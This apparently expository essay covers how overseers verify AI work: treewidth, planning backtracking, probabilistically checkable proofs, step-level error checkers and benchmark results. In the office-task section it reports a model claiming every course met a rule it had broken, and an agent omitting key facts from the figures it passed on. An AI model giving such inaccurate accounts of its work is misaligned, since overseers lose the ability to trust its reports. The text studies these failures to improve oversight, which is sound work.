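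In the triangle of A, B and C, whichever task comes last has rules with both earlier ones. The pairwise tests show that C has a day compatible with A's and a day compatible with B's, but not that one day is compatible with both, so someone has to consider all three tasks together. Freuder's condition is that search needs no backtracking if the consistency tests cover more tasks at a time than the width. For a width of two, that means testing triples as well as pairs. However, the tests may add new rules and so increase the width.

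Graphs with loops can still be manageable if the overseer puts the tasks into overlapping groups. Every rule must fall inside at least one group, and the groups must link up as a tree in which all the groups containing a given task are connected. She can then list the valid combinations inside each group and compare neighbouring groups as if each were one large task. *Treewidth*, written w, is the size of the largest group minus one, for the grouping that makes this number smallest. With n tasks and d options for each, the work is roughly

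n × d^(w+1).

The exponent comes from the largest group, which has w + 1 tasks and so up to d^(w+1) combinations.

| Treewidth | Tasks in the largest group | Combinations for 100 tasks and ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 100 million |
| 20 | 21 | 10²³ |

If a rule connects every pair of tasks, the largest group contains all 100 and grouping saves nothing. The overseer could still confirm a finished timetable by checking each of the 4,950 pairs.

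The ring of 101 tasks has a treewidth of only 2. The overseer can put task 1 in every group, starting with tasks 1, 2 and 3, then tasks 1, 3 and 4, and so on. She carries what she learns about task 1's day from each group to the next, and the contradiction appears in the last group, where she checks task 101 against task 1. She considers only about 800 combinations, even though the contradiction involves every task. The procedure finds a timetable whenever one exists, so a low treewidth also makes it easier to show that there is none.

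The barrier estimate also has a treewidth of 2 if the overseer wants to adjust its figures to fit a budget, because each calculation joins three quantities. Adding the dependency that the estimate missed, between the wall's height and its price, keeps the treewidth at 2 because it only requires one more group of three, containing the height, the area and the price. The problem there was that nobody had noticed the dependency, not that the search required too much computation.

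Treewidth, which researchers have since used to divide tasks for language models, measures how hard a problem could be given the shape of its graph. A problem's rules may make it easier than its graph suggests. In *Hybrid tractable CSPs which generalize tree structure*, Cooper, Jeavons and Salamon identify a class of problems that computers can still solve efficiently and that is much larger than the class of tree-structured problems. Its defining feature, which they call the broken-triangle property, depends on what the rules allow as well as on which tasks they connect. An overseer whose tasks form a tangled graph may therefore need a global search, but the graph alone doesn't prove that she does.

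### How far back a repair has to go

When part of a plan fails, someone has to decide which earlier choices to reopen. Staud, in *A Formal Analysis of Hierarchical Planning with Multi-Level Abstraction*, a workshop paper from November 2025, classifies planning problems by how far that backtracking has to reach. In its main example, a program designs a city by choosing quarters, such as a park or an industrial quarter, and then designs the buildings in each quarter separately. Staud names three classes:

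- In EX1, the program can always complete a quarter whose preconditions hold, so it never has to revise the list of quarters.
- In EX2, a quarter may turn out to be impossible, for example because of a hidden environmental hazard. Redesigning the inside of another quarter can't help, so the program returns to the city plan and chooses a different quarter.
- EX3 includes every planning problem, even those where a quarter fails because of how the program designed an earlier one. Houses may have no electricity because no earlier quarter has a power plant, and the program may have to reopen a quarter that it had already finished.

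Staud derives the largest number of states (partial plans) the program may have to visit in each class. Here n is the number of quarters, k is the number of alternatives for each quarter, and B is the number of states in the search inside one quarter. The last column uses the invented values n = 5, k = 3 and B = 1,000.

| Kind of problem | States visited at worst | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EX1 | n × B | 5,000 |
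| EX2 | n × k × B | 15,000 |
| EX3 | n × kⁿ × B | 1,215,000 |
| Any, if the program searches all quarters together | Bⁿ | 10¹⁵ |

The gap between EX2 and EX3 grows exponentially with the number of quarters, because the program can replace a failed quarter in EX2 without changing the others, but may have to try every combination of alternatives in EX3. The EX3 figure is probably too low for the general case, because Staud's proof assumes that the program can design each quarter independently once it has chosen the combination. In some EX3 problems, the details inside one quarter determine whether another is possible. Both figures are worst-case calculations, not measurements of a working planner.

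Writing a dependency into the higher-level plan can move a problem from EX3 to EX2. If the city plan records whether the city has a power plant, which the houses need, the program can use the plan to choose an industrial quarter first. Otherwise the need may emerge only halfway through designing the houses, and the program then has to search the earlier quarters for a remedy. Hugh did the same in the earlier example when he included the wall's height in his question about the price.

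The program also saves work if it can predict which quarters will fail before designing them. For EX2 problems with k alternatives, Staud shows that a predictor with accuracy p multiplies the smallest possible search by at most 1 + (1 − p)(k − 1) on average. With 90% accuracy and three alternatives, the search is on average at most 20% longer than with a perfect predictor. This assumes the predictor's errors are independent. If the predictor systematically misjudges one kind of quarter, the search could take much longer for a city with many such quarters.

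### Why spot checks miss a lone flaw

An overseer who has a full record but no time to read all of it might check some steps at random. If 1,000 steps contain one flaw and she checks 50 of them, she has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. For a 95% chance, she would have to check 950.

Spot checks work much better when flaws are common. Fifty checks have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of ten flaws, and more than a 99% chance of finding at least one of 100. They are therefore good for estimating how many citations in a report are careless, but not for approving a proof, in which a single false step can make the conclusion worthless.

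A random check would be much more likely to catch a lone flaw if somebody could rewrite the record so that the flaw affected a large share of it. Error-correcting codes do this for stored data. Suppose a record consists of the numbers 3 and 5. A computer can draw the straight line that has height 3 at position 1 and height 5 at position 2, then store the line's height at 100 positions. If the second number changes to 6, the line changes too. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the old and new lists differ in at least 99 of the 100 positions, and someone who compares them at one random position will almost certainly notice the change.

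### The PCP theorem

A proof checker has a harder task than this because she has no correct list to compare with. She has to test whether the rewritten record is consistent with itself and with the rules. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that this is possible for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which includes timetabling. This result is called the *PCP theorem*, after "probabilistically checkable proofs".

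Under the theorem, anyone with a valid solution can rewrite it as a proof in a special format. A checker then reads a fixed number of symbols at randomly chosen places, however long the solution is. According to the formal statement in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010), the checker always accepts a correct proof of a true claim, and accepts any supposed proof of a false claim with a probability of at most one half. Repeating the check 20 times with fresh random choices reduces that probability to less than one in a million.

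Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, proves the theorem by considering the smallest fraction of a set of rules that any attempted solution must break. In the ring of 101 tasks, this fraction is 1 in 101 because a timetable can obey every rule but one, so a checker who tests one rule at random will probably miss the violation. Dinur repeatedly transforms the rules in a way that guarantees the new rules have a solution whenever the original ones do. If the original rules have no solution, every attempted solution to the new ones breaks at least some fixed fraction of them, so a few random tests are likely to find a violation.

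The statement being checked has to be formal. Babai and colleagues discuss proofs too long for one person to check, such as that of the classification of finite simple groups, a basic result in algebra whose proof runs to an estimated 15,000 pages. A computer can check such a proof only against a precise statement that includes all the definitions, axioms and rules of inference. Babai and colleagues expect these statements to be "very large and ugly". The statement also has to be written in an error-correcting code, because the checker reads so little that she wouldn't notice a small change in a long statement and might accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

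With the method of Babai and colleagues, one reliable personal computer could monitor many supercomputers running unreliable software. But Arun and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that producing a short cryptographic proof that a computer ran a program correctly took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. A proof for one training step of a network with 125 million parameters took about 15 minutes. Having two parties do the work and refereeing any dispute took less than ten times as much computation as the original program, but it required one of them to be honest.

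Fuzzy judgements, such as the choice of a 0.8 m margin, also have no formal statement to prove, so the theorem has nothing to re-encode. And when a check fails, the overseer learns that the proof is bad but not which of the original steps to repair, a difficulty that also arises in debate.

### Proving that no solution exists

The term "locally checkable" comes from *distributed computing*, the study of networks of computers that each have access to only part of the network. In *What Can Be Computed Locally?* (1995), Naor and Stockmeyer defined a *locally checkable labelling* as a way of assigning labels, such as colours or days, that the computers can verify by each checking its surroundings out to a fixed distance. The definition lists the permitted neighbourhoods, and a labelling is valid if every computer's surroundings match one of them.

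Naor and Stockmeyer also asked whether the computers could *find* such a labelling by looking only a fixed distance. Often they can't. If each computer in a ring must have one of three colours and differ from its neighbours, it can check a finished colouring by looking at those two neighbours. But no method can produce the colouring in a time that stays the same as the ring grows. Naor and Stockmeyer also proved that no general procedure can decide, for every problem of this kind, whether a local method of solving it exists. Researchers have since found the answer for many families of problems, and *Is a LOCAL algorithm computable?* (2026) calls the classification near-complete.

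In *Locally Checkable Proofs in Distributed Computing*, Göös and Suomela (2016) added notes to help the checkers. Someone who knows the whole network writes a short note for each computer, and each computer then checks its surroundings and the notes there. If the claim is true, some set of notes must lead every computer to accept it. If the claim is false, at least one computer must reject it, whatever the notes contain. The length of the notes measures how much global information the local checks need.

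The two-day timetable shows how much this can vary. Without notes, a checker in a long ring of tasks has to look most of the way round to tell whether the number of tasks is odd or even. If a valid timetable exists, it can serve as the notes. Each task then needs only one bit, Monday or Tuesday, which its checker compares with the neighbouring tasks' bits.

If no timetable exists, the notes have to serve as proof of that. The graph must then contain a loop with an odd number of tasks, so the notes can number the tasks around it, and the check at each one can confirm that its neighbours have the right numbers. Tasks elsewhere in the graph need notes that locate the loop, because otherwise the notes at every task could falsely place it somewhere else. These notes give the name of one task on the loop and the number of steps to it, and the check at each task confirms that some neighbour is one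 step closer. The numbers get longer as the graph grows, and Göös and Suomela proved that no set of notes can avoid this growth.

Proving that no timetable exists is much harder with three days. The last column is only a rough guide because it leaves out constant factors.

| Claim about a connected graph of n tasks | Bits in each note | For 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A two-day timetable exists | 1 | 1 |
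| No two-day timetable exists | About log n | 10 |
| No three-day timetable exists | At least about n² / log n | 100,000 |
| Any claim at all, with the whole graph in every note | About n² | 1,000,000 |

For the three-day problem, each checker needs almost as much information as a complete copy of the graph, so the checkers can work locally only if each one is given nearly the whole problem.

Some claims that no better solution exists are much easier to prove. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara can review only the hydrology and cost sections of the barrier project, while Dev can review those and the legal and ecological sections. Each person can take one section, and each section needs one reviewer. The AI system assigns Ann to hydrology, Ben to costs and Dev to law, and claims that no assignment covers all four sections. It can support this by listing hydrology, costs and Dev. Every possible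 pairing of a person with a section includes at least one of these three, and an assignment can use each of them only once, so it can have at most three pairs.

A checker can verify the list one pairing at a time, without considering any alternative assignment. Göös and Suomela (2011), in *Locally Checkable Proofs*, show that this always works for this kind of matching between two groups, and that each person or section needs only one bit to mark whether it is on the list. When some pairings are worth more than others, longer notes can similarly prove that no assignment has a higher total value. To check whether an AI system has found the best assignment, an overseer can therefore ask it for the notes along with the answer.

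## How does one wrong step affect the steps that rest on it?

Suppose the AI system estimating the cost of the flood barrier misreads the peak water level as 2.3 m instead of 3.2 m. It adds the 0.8 m margin and gets a height of 3.1 m, then an area of 1,550 square metres and a cost of $3.1 million. Each calculation follows correctly from its inputs, but the estimate is $900,000 too low, and the wall would be 0.1 m below the actual peak water level.

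One mistake has produced four wrong figures. An overseer who knows which of the four came first can correct it and recompute the other three. If she starts with the cost, she will find no error in the multiplication.

### Native errors and accumulation errors

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a step can be wrong. A *native error* is a fault in the step itself, such as a miscalculation or an inference that doesn't follow. An *accumulation error* is a step that is valid given its premises but wrong because a premise is wrong. The misread water level is a native error, and the height, area and cost are accumulation errors.

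To tell them apart, a checker has to know each step's premises, which Mukherjee and colleagues define as the smallest set of earlier steps from which someone can verify the step. The premises of the area are the height and the length, because nobody can verify the multiplication without both. The price isn't needed. AI systems seldom list their premises, so the researchers had language models extract them. In one version, the model read the solution so far and named all the premises of the newest step. In the other, it answered a separate question about each earlier step. The second version took many more calls and gave worse results, because the model tended to include steps that mattered only indirectly, as the water level does to the cost.

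A model then looked for miscalculations by reading each step alone, and for faulty inferences by reading each step with its premises. A program rather than a model found accumulation errors, by following the links and marking every valid step that had a wrong premise.

The test data were 607 step-by-step solutions to school and competition maths problems. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the original solutions. About a third of the solutions reached the right answer and a third reached a wrong one. In the rest, GPT-4o had planted an error in a correct solution and adjusted the later steps to match. A stronger model, o1-preview, labelled the steps. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the error labels in five. The labels included 764 native errors and 741 accumulation errors, so nearly half of the wrong steps were wrong only because their inputs were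 wrong.

The next table gives the share of steps that two models labelled correctly, in solutions to grade-school problems that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model and what it read | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | 97% | 61% | 12% |
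| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |

Much of the gain on accumulation errors probably comes from the program that follows the links, since the models were very poor at noticing such errors unaided. The method also raised more false alarms. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on fully correct solutions fell from 96% to 78%. Both models were better at finding planted errors than natural ones, so experiments that rely on planted errors may overstate checkers' ability. The models in the table date from 2024, and a 2026 comparison described below suggests stronger models gain less from this method.

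### Correcting the error and rechecking what rests on it

Once the premises are on record, an overseer can repair a piece of work in five steps:

1. Put the steps in an order in which each one comes after its premises.
2. Check them in that order and stop at the first that fails. Its premises have all passed, so the fault should lie in the step itself.
3. Correct that step.
4. Follow the arrows forward and mark every step they reach as unconfirmed.
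5. Recompute and recheck the unconfirmed steps, in the same order.

For the barrier, the overseer checks the 2.3 m figure against the water-level records, corrects it to 3.2 m, and marks the height, area and cost as unconfirmed. Rechecking those three takes a minute. If she rechecked everything, she would also have to review the site survey, the safety standard and the builders' quotes, which are the slow parts.

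Sometimes she can stop even earlier. Suppose the builders round every height up to the next half metre. If she then corrects the level from 3.2 m to 3.1 m, the height is still 4.0 m, and the earlier verdicts on the area and the cost remain valid.

How much work selective rechecking saves depends on the shape of the dependency graph. Suppose a report adds up 1,024 figures by adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. A wrong figure affects only ten of the 1,023 additions. If the report instead keeps a running total, a mistake in the first figure affects every addition. The maths solutions in Mukherjee and colleagues' data look more like a running total. They have 7.3 steps on average, and the longest chain of dependencies has a length of about six, so an early error affects most later steps and selective rechecking saves little.

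### Truth maintenance

Researchers worked out this kind of repair in the 1970s. The step-by-step timetable search described earlier used *chronological backtracking*, which always undoes the most recent choice, even one that had nothing to do with the failure. In *dependency-directed backtracking*, the program instead follows recorded reasons back from a contradiction to the assumptions behind it, and withdraws one of those assumptions. *DeepRewind* (2026), which applies the idea to AI research assistants, cites Stallman and Sussman (1977) and Doyle (1979) as its classical sources.

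Doyle's *truth maintenance system* stores a justification for each belief. *PACMI* (2026) describes how, when a justification loses its support, such a system relabels the beliefs that depend on it. A belief with a second, separate justification can survive. For example, if a local rule requires flood walls to be 4.0 m high in any case, that height stands even when the water level turns out to be wrong. In 1986, Johan de Kleer introduced a version that records which assumptions each conclusion needs, so several possibilities can exist side by side. An engineer who can't tell whether a smudged record shows 2.3 m or 3.2 m could keep both cost estimates, $3.1 million and $4.0 million, until someone finds a clearer copy.

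*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) points out that the same principle underlies build systems, the everyday software tools that recompile only the parts of a program that a change affects. In 2026, several groups applied it to the notes that AI agents store between tasks. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proposes revising everything downstream of a changed source. It also proposes revising everything downstream of any earlier failed check that is still unresolved, because a second change could otherwise hide the unfinished repair.

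A build system can get its dependencies from files that programmers wrote for the purpose, but an agent's notes are in ordinary prose, so PACMI has a language model infer which notes a new piece of evidence affects. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) acknowledges that, in its own system, a wrong judgement about a dependency can cause a missed revision or an unnecessary one.

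### Three depths of backtracking

When a check fails, the overseer has to decide how far back to go. She may need to redo a step, revise a premise, or replace the decomposition.

| Depth | Example in the barrier estimate | What she can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Redo a step | The AI system multiplied 4.0 m by 500 m and wrote 200 m² | Everything that doesn't rest on the area |
| Revise a premise | The height is lower than a known flood because the AI system misread the water level | Everything that doesn't rest on the water level |
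| Replace the decomposition | Builders don't price flood walls by area | Only results that the new decomposition also uses, such as the height and the length |

An overseer often can't tell from the failed check alone which depth is right. Mukherjee and colleagues' instructions for labelling errors include a *planning error*, for a solution whose whole approach cannot work, such as one that solves for the wrong variable. This label applies to the whole solution, not to any one step. If the overseer keeps redoing steps in such a solution, every step will end up correct, but the solution will still address the wrong problem.

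Redoing a step and revising a premise both rely on the recorded arrows. Suppose the builders' quotes were for three-metre walls, so the price was fair while everyone believed the wall would be 3.1 m high. When the overseer corrects the water level, the required wall height rises to 4.0 m and the price becomes too low. No arrow runs from the height to the price, so the five-step procedure leaves the price confirmed and the overseer has no reason to reopen it.

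An unnecessary arrow does less harm than a missing one. If the record wrongly shows the length resting on the water level, the overseer pays for a second survey and gets the same answer. A missing arrow weakens the check of one step and of every later step that relies on it, so Mukherjee and colleagues judged premise extraction mainly by the share of true premises that a model found. GPT-4o found 94% on the grade-school problems, whose solutions contain about 11 premise links on average. If a model independently has a 6% chance of missing each link, only about half of the solutions with 11 links will have a complete record.

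A program can test some properties of a graph exactly, such as whether it contains a loop. Bąba (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, found that a language model reviewing graphs caught nearly all the structural faults that the experimenters had planted, but also objected to almost one in ten correct graphs. An exact test for loops doesn't raise such false alarms, but it can't find the missing arrow between the height and the price, because the graph has no loop with or without that arrow.

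### How much to check at once

An overseer who doesn't trust the dependency arrows can check larger pieces. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the size of the unit and the amount of earlier work the checker sees as separate choices. A unit can range from a single calculation to a whole paragraph, and the earlier work can range from the direct premises alone to everything that has already passed.

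Small units with few premises show exactly where an error is and keep irrelevant material away from the checker. But the premises must be extracted correctly, and Fang and colleagues consider this unreliable in loosely written prose. For proofs and calculations, they recommend checking single steps with their direct premises. For ordinary writing, they recommend checking whole paragraphs with all the earlier approved text. In both cases, a language model checks each unit after its premises and stops at the first failure. If the whole solution is one unit, the method becomes an ordinary read-through.

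A checker who gets the barrier's height and price as one unit may notice that they don't match, even if no arrow links them. But when a large unit fails, someone still has to find the faulty line inside it.

A checker may also be unsure whether a step is sound. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method that carries this uncertainty forward to later steps. ARES goes through the solution many times. On each pass, a language model estimates how likely it is that the claims accepted so far support the next one, and the program accepts the claim with that probability. A step's score is the average of its estimates over all the passes.

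Suppose the model assigns a 60% chance that the smudged record supports a level of 3.2 m. On about 60% of the passes, the program accepts the level, and the height, the area and the cost follow from it. On the other passes, it doesn't accept the level, so the three later figures are unsupported too. All four figures therefore score about 0.6. The score doesn't drop from one step to the next because the later steps add no further doubt.

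For a solution with m steps, You and colleagues prove that

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

passes are enough to put every score within ε of its true average, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, a solution of ten steps needs 300 passes and one of 100 steps needs 415. The guarantee covers only the error from sampling. If the model systematically misjudges what supports what, further passes will repeat the misjudgement.

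On very long artificial chains of reasoning, ARES achieved an F1 score (a measure that falls with both missed errors and false alarms) of 90.3%, which was 27.6 points better than earlier methods. On PRMBench, a standard test of error-finding, it had no advantage over a model that read the whole solution. ARES scored 64.0% against 64.3% for that model when both used GPT-4o-mini, and 63.6% against 67.5% when both used Qwen3-4B.

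### Tracing a visible error to its source

The five-step procedure assumes that the first step to fail is the one that introduced the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that this is often false, because a bad step can look plausible until later steps expose it. In one of their examples, an AI system explains why a ten-year-old boy has diabetes. In step 2, it settles on a cause without support. In steps 3 and 4, it describes genetic risk and immune cells in a way any doctor would accept. Only step 5 contains an obvious error, a mention of beta cells that produce furosemide, a drug. Graph of Verification identified step 5 as the source of the error, but the benchmark places it at step 2.

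Wang and colleagues' method, PRO, checks whether the earlier work supports each block of reasoning and whether that block supports the next one. If a block passes the first test but fails the second, PRO splits it and the next block into smaller pieces and checks again. A language model then names up to five places where the error could have started. For each, it rewrites the suspect block and checks whether the inconsistency goes away.

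A successful rewrite doesn't prove that the source of the error was identified correctly. Suppose someone notices that the 3.1 m wall is lower than a flood mark at 3.2 m on a nearby bridge. Changing the water level to 3.2 m removes the conflict, but so does raising the margin from 0.8 m to 1.7 m, even though the margin was correct. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a successful repair as only one piece of evidence. In the barrier case, the overseer would still have to check the water-level records.

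They compared PRO with the premise-based method of Mukherjee and colleagues, with Graph of Verification, and with a single reading of the whole solution. The test sets were 400 solutions to grade-school maths problems and 450 pieces of medical reasoning, half of which contained planted errors. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest of the four models tested.

| Method | Maths: first error located | Maths: correct solutions accepted | Medicine: first error located | Medicine: correct solutions accepted |
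|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole | 81% | 79% | 45% | 33% |
| Premises only | 78% | 83% | 24% | 68% |
| Graph of Verification | 80% | 95% | 34% | 59% |
| PRO | 81% | 95% | 42% | 49% |

With this model, no piecewise method located more errors in the maths solutions than a single reading did. But the piecewise methods raised fewer false alarms, with Graph of Verification and PRO rejecting about 5% of the correct solutions and the single reading rejecting 21%. The single reading's maths figures come from a published leaderboard, so the conditions may have differed. With an older and weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B, either Graph of Verification or PRO raised the share of errors located from 46% to 68%. In medicine, no method located even half of the errors with any of the four models, and where PRO located more errors, it often rejected more sound reasoning too.

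PRO depends on its last stage, which chooses between the candidate sources. Without that stage, Qwen2.5-32B located only 45% of the errors in the maths solutions, compared with 56% when it used none of PRO's three additions. Noticing a conflict earlier evidently helps little without then tracing it to its source.

Distance also makes tracing harder. In an artificial task of adding up a triangle of numbers, Graph of Verification scored 99% on triangles of size two and 47% on those of size eight, while PRO's score fell from 98% to 57%.

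### Is a valid step wrong if its premise is wrong?

Error-finding benchmarks differ in how they label a step like "1,550 m² × $2,000 per m² = $3.1 million", where the arithmetic is right but an input comes from an earlier error. Mukherjee and colleagues give such steps a separate label. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a set of AI-written reasoning about sound recordings, marks a step as wrong if it uses an earlier error as a premise, but as correct if it only restates the error. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) judges facts and inferences separately. In its example, an answer overstates the population of Texas and concludes that Texas has more people than California. The conclusion is labeled logically correct because it follows from the stated figures.

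| Benchmark's rule | Label for the cost step |
|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Accumulation error |
| Zhao and colleagues | Wrong, with the same type of error as the misreading |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Logically correct |

If the original mistake had been a faulty inference instead of a false fact, Jacovi and colleagues would have left the correctness of the next inference undefined. A checker that approves the cost step is therefore right on one benchmark and wrong on the other two, so its scores on the three are not comparable. Benchmarks that require a checker to find only the first wrong step avoid the question of how to label the steps that rest on it. An overseer can avoid it too, by recording separately whether each step follows from its inputs and whether she can rely on its result.

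### How errors add up over many steps

If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 90% chance that all are right, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. This calculation counts only mistakes that originate in a step, since a step that follows validly from a wrong premise can be wrong without any new mistake.

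The chance of a flawless result depends heavily on whether errors are independent. An error rate of 1% means an average of one native error per 100 steps, whether or not the steps are related, but it doesn't determine how often there are none. If all 100 steps always succeed or fail together, the chance of a flawless result is 99%. If exactly one step fails every time, with each step equally likely to fail, the chance is zero. Shared causes, such as a misunderstood term, tend to bunch errors together. Multiplying is still exact for dependent steps if 99% is each step's chance of being right *given that all the earlier ones were*, but a success rate measured on separate problems may differ.

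The sum also treats any single error as fatal. One error does invalidate a proof, but a final answer can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check two reasoning models' solutions to 146 competition problems. The models gave the right answer 80% of the time, but only 40% of the solutions had sound reasoning. In some of the unsound solutions, the model had guessed the general answer from a few examples. An overseer who needs only the answer may accept that, but anyone who builds on the reasoning will be building on its errors too.

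Checking improves the odds only if the checker is accurate. Suppose one of 100 steps is wrong and no other step depends on it. At the rates GPT-4o achieved when given premises in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment, it would have a 55% chance of identifying the error and would also reject about six of the 99 correct steps. Each false alarm would also cast doubt on the steps that depend on the rejected one.

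## How can every part pass while the whole is wrong?

A perfect checker, who never misses a wrong step and never rejects a right one, can still approve work that is wrong as a whole. In the flood-barrier estimate, the price and the height each passed, but the price was for a lower wall. Similarly, a checker who knows that ten studies each have a 10% error rate, but wrongly assumes that their errors are unrelated, can be far too confident in what they jointly support. In both cases the checker is missing a fact about how the parts relate, which she can't find by examining any one part more closely.

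### Requirements and facts that fall between subtasks

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to review its software subscriptions and recommend which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Surge AI, uses this task to illustrate how sensible steps can lead to a bad recommendation.

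| What the agent does | Why the step looks right | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Converts every contract to a monthly cost | The costs become comparable | One annual contract renews itself next week, and the comparison hides the deadline |
| Counts how many people log in to each tool | The count of people is accurate | A tool that other software uses heavily looks idle |
| Cancels a cheap tool that few people use | The budget gap closes | A tool that the company is keeping relied on it |
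| Lists the spending in the finance workbook | The list is consistent | Staff paid for other subscriptions on their own cards |

These failures need different remedies. No subtask in the comparison covers deadlines, so a checker can approve every conversion without seeing a deadline. If the overseer adds the subtask "list every contract that renews this month", an ordinary local check will catch the problem. In the case of the tool that looked idle, the agent had noticed that most of the activity came from other software but left this out of the figures it passed on. There the overseer needs a fuller report from an existing subtask rather than a new subtask. Nobody can find the missing subscriptions by checking the workbook against itself, because the evidence is in the staff's expense claims.

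Ritchie and colleagues also describe real failures. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5, on office tasks and examined 103 tasks that it had failed before the training and passed afterwards. One task was to plan a student's courses, all at second-year level. Before the training, the model noted this rule and correctly ruled out STAT1010, but then put it back while fixing an overloaded semester and claimed that every course met the rule. In another task, the model before training read part of a library spreadsheet, extracted 44 books and checked that the file was in order, but not that it covered the whole catalogue. The trained model compared two views of the spreadsheet and found the same 347 history authors in both before using the data.

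The researchers chose these cases because they were clear, so the cases don't show how often such failures occur. The previous section described backtracking by rechecking only what depends on a corrected step. In the timetable case, this works if the dependency graph has a point for the rule about second-year courses, with an arrow to it from every course. Otherwise, the overseer can fix the semester, recheck it and miss the broken rule.

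Precisely specified parts can also be combined wrongly. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that books a restaurant for a group. It has three sound subroutines. One asks a person for their preferred restaurants, one finds a restaurant that suits everybody, and one books a table. If the agent asks everyone, finds the overlap and then books, it makes one reservation. If it books every restaurant that anyone mentions and looks for the overlap afterwards, six friends with three favourites each could end up with 18 reservations. Both programs use the same three subroutines, so testing each subroutine separately can't distinguish them.

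### True statements in a false order

A writer can mislead readers without stating anything false. Suppose Mike was violent towards Amy, and she left him and later went out with John. If an account describes her date with John before the violence, readers will wrongly think that the date provoked it.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether automatic evaluators detect this kind of error. They had a language model, GPT-4o mini, split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events. A program shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new account one event at a time, treating each as happening after the one before. The researchers set the difficulty by the share of event pairs whose order was reversed, from 80–90% in the easiest accounts to 5–15% in the hardest. People checked the accounts based on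 50 of the summaries and found that, at each difficulty level, at least 96% had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events intact.

Each evaluator scored how well the accounts matched the original book or transcript. The table shows how many times out of 100 comparisons each evaluator rated a correct account above a false one. An evaluator that guessed would get 50.

| Evaluator | Unit it checks | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
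|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | The whole account | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| AlignScore | One sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| FactScore, using GPT-4o mini | One fact | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | One fact, then the order of events | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FactScore checks only individual facts, and the correct and false accounts contain the same ones, so it does no better than chance at telling them apart. A stronger model inside FactScore would not help, because it would only confirm more reliably that each fact is true.

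Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to add the missing check. It separates events from descriptions, such as a person's age, whose order doesn't matter. Its score is

α × E × O + (1 − α) × D,

where α is the share of facts that are events, E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that are true, and O is the share of pairs of true events that are in the right order.

DoveScore still has difficulty detecting small changes in order. Suppose a false account contains eight events and two descriptions, all individually true, but 3 of the 28 pairs of events are in the wrong order. It scores 0.8 × 25/28 + 0.2, or about 0.91. If the evaluator wrongly rejects one event in the correct account, that account scores 0.8 × 7/8 + 0.2 = 0.90 and ranks below the false one. At the hardest level, DoveScore did slightly worse than the same model reading the whole account.

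Reading the whole was also unreliable, with an average score of only 64.2. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The experiment also uses accounts deliberately arranged to mislead, so it can't show how often an AI system produces a misleading account by accident.

### Two AI-written papers that experts rejected

Research papers are a natural test because they have many checkable steps and a conclusion that depends on all of them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra credit for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

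The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and reproduced their own results. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, and found faults in individual parts as well as in each paper as a whole.

| Question | Faults in the parts | Faults in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Can one control a language model's personality by adjusting its internal weights? | Traits that looked hand-picked, small training sets, and a measure based on words typical of each trait | No practical use shown, since an existing method did as well under equal conditions |
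| Can one detect from inside a model for tabular data that new data have made it unreliable? | Mostly artificial shifts in the data, and a rival method rebuilt from scratch although its code was public | A few failed signals presented as proof that no signal works, and a proposed test close to earlier work |

The criticisms of the personality paper's parts would probably have been enough for a rejection. The paper on tabular data is a clearer case of sound parts and an unsound whole. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, wrote that in his experience the signals the agent tried do fail, so these results were probably right. But he called the step from these results to "no signal can work" a "huge leap", and said it invalidated one of the paper's main contributions.

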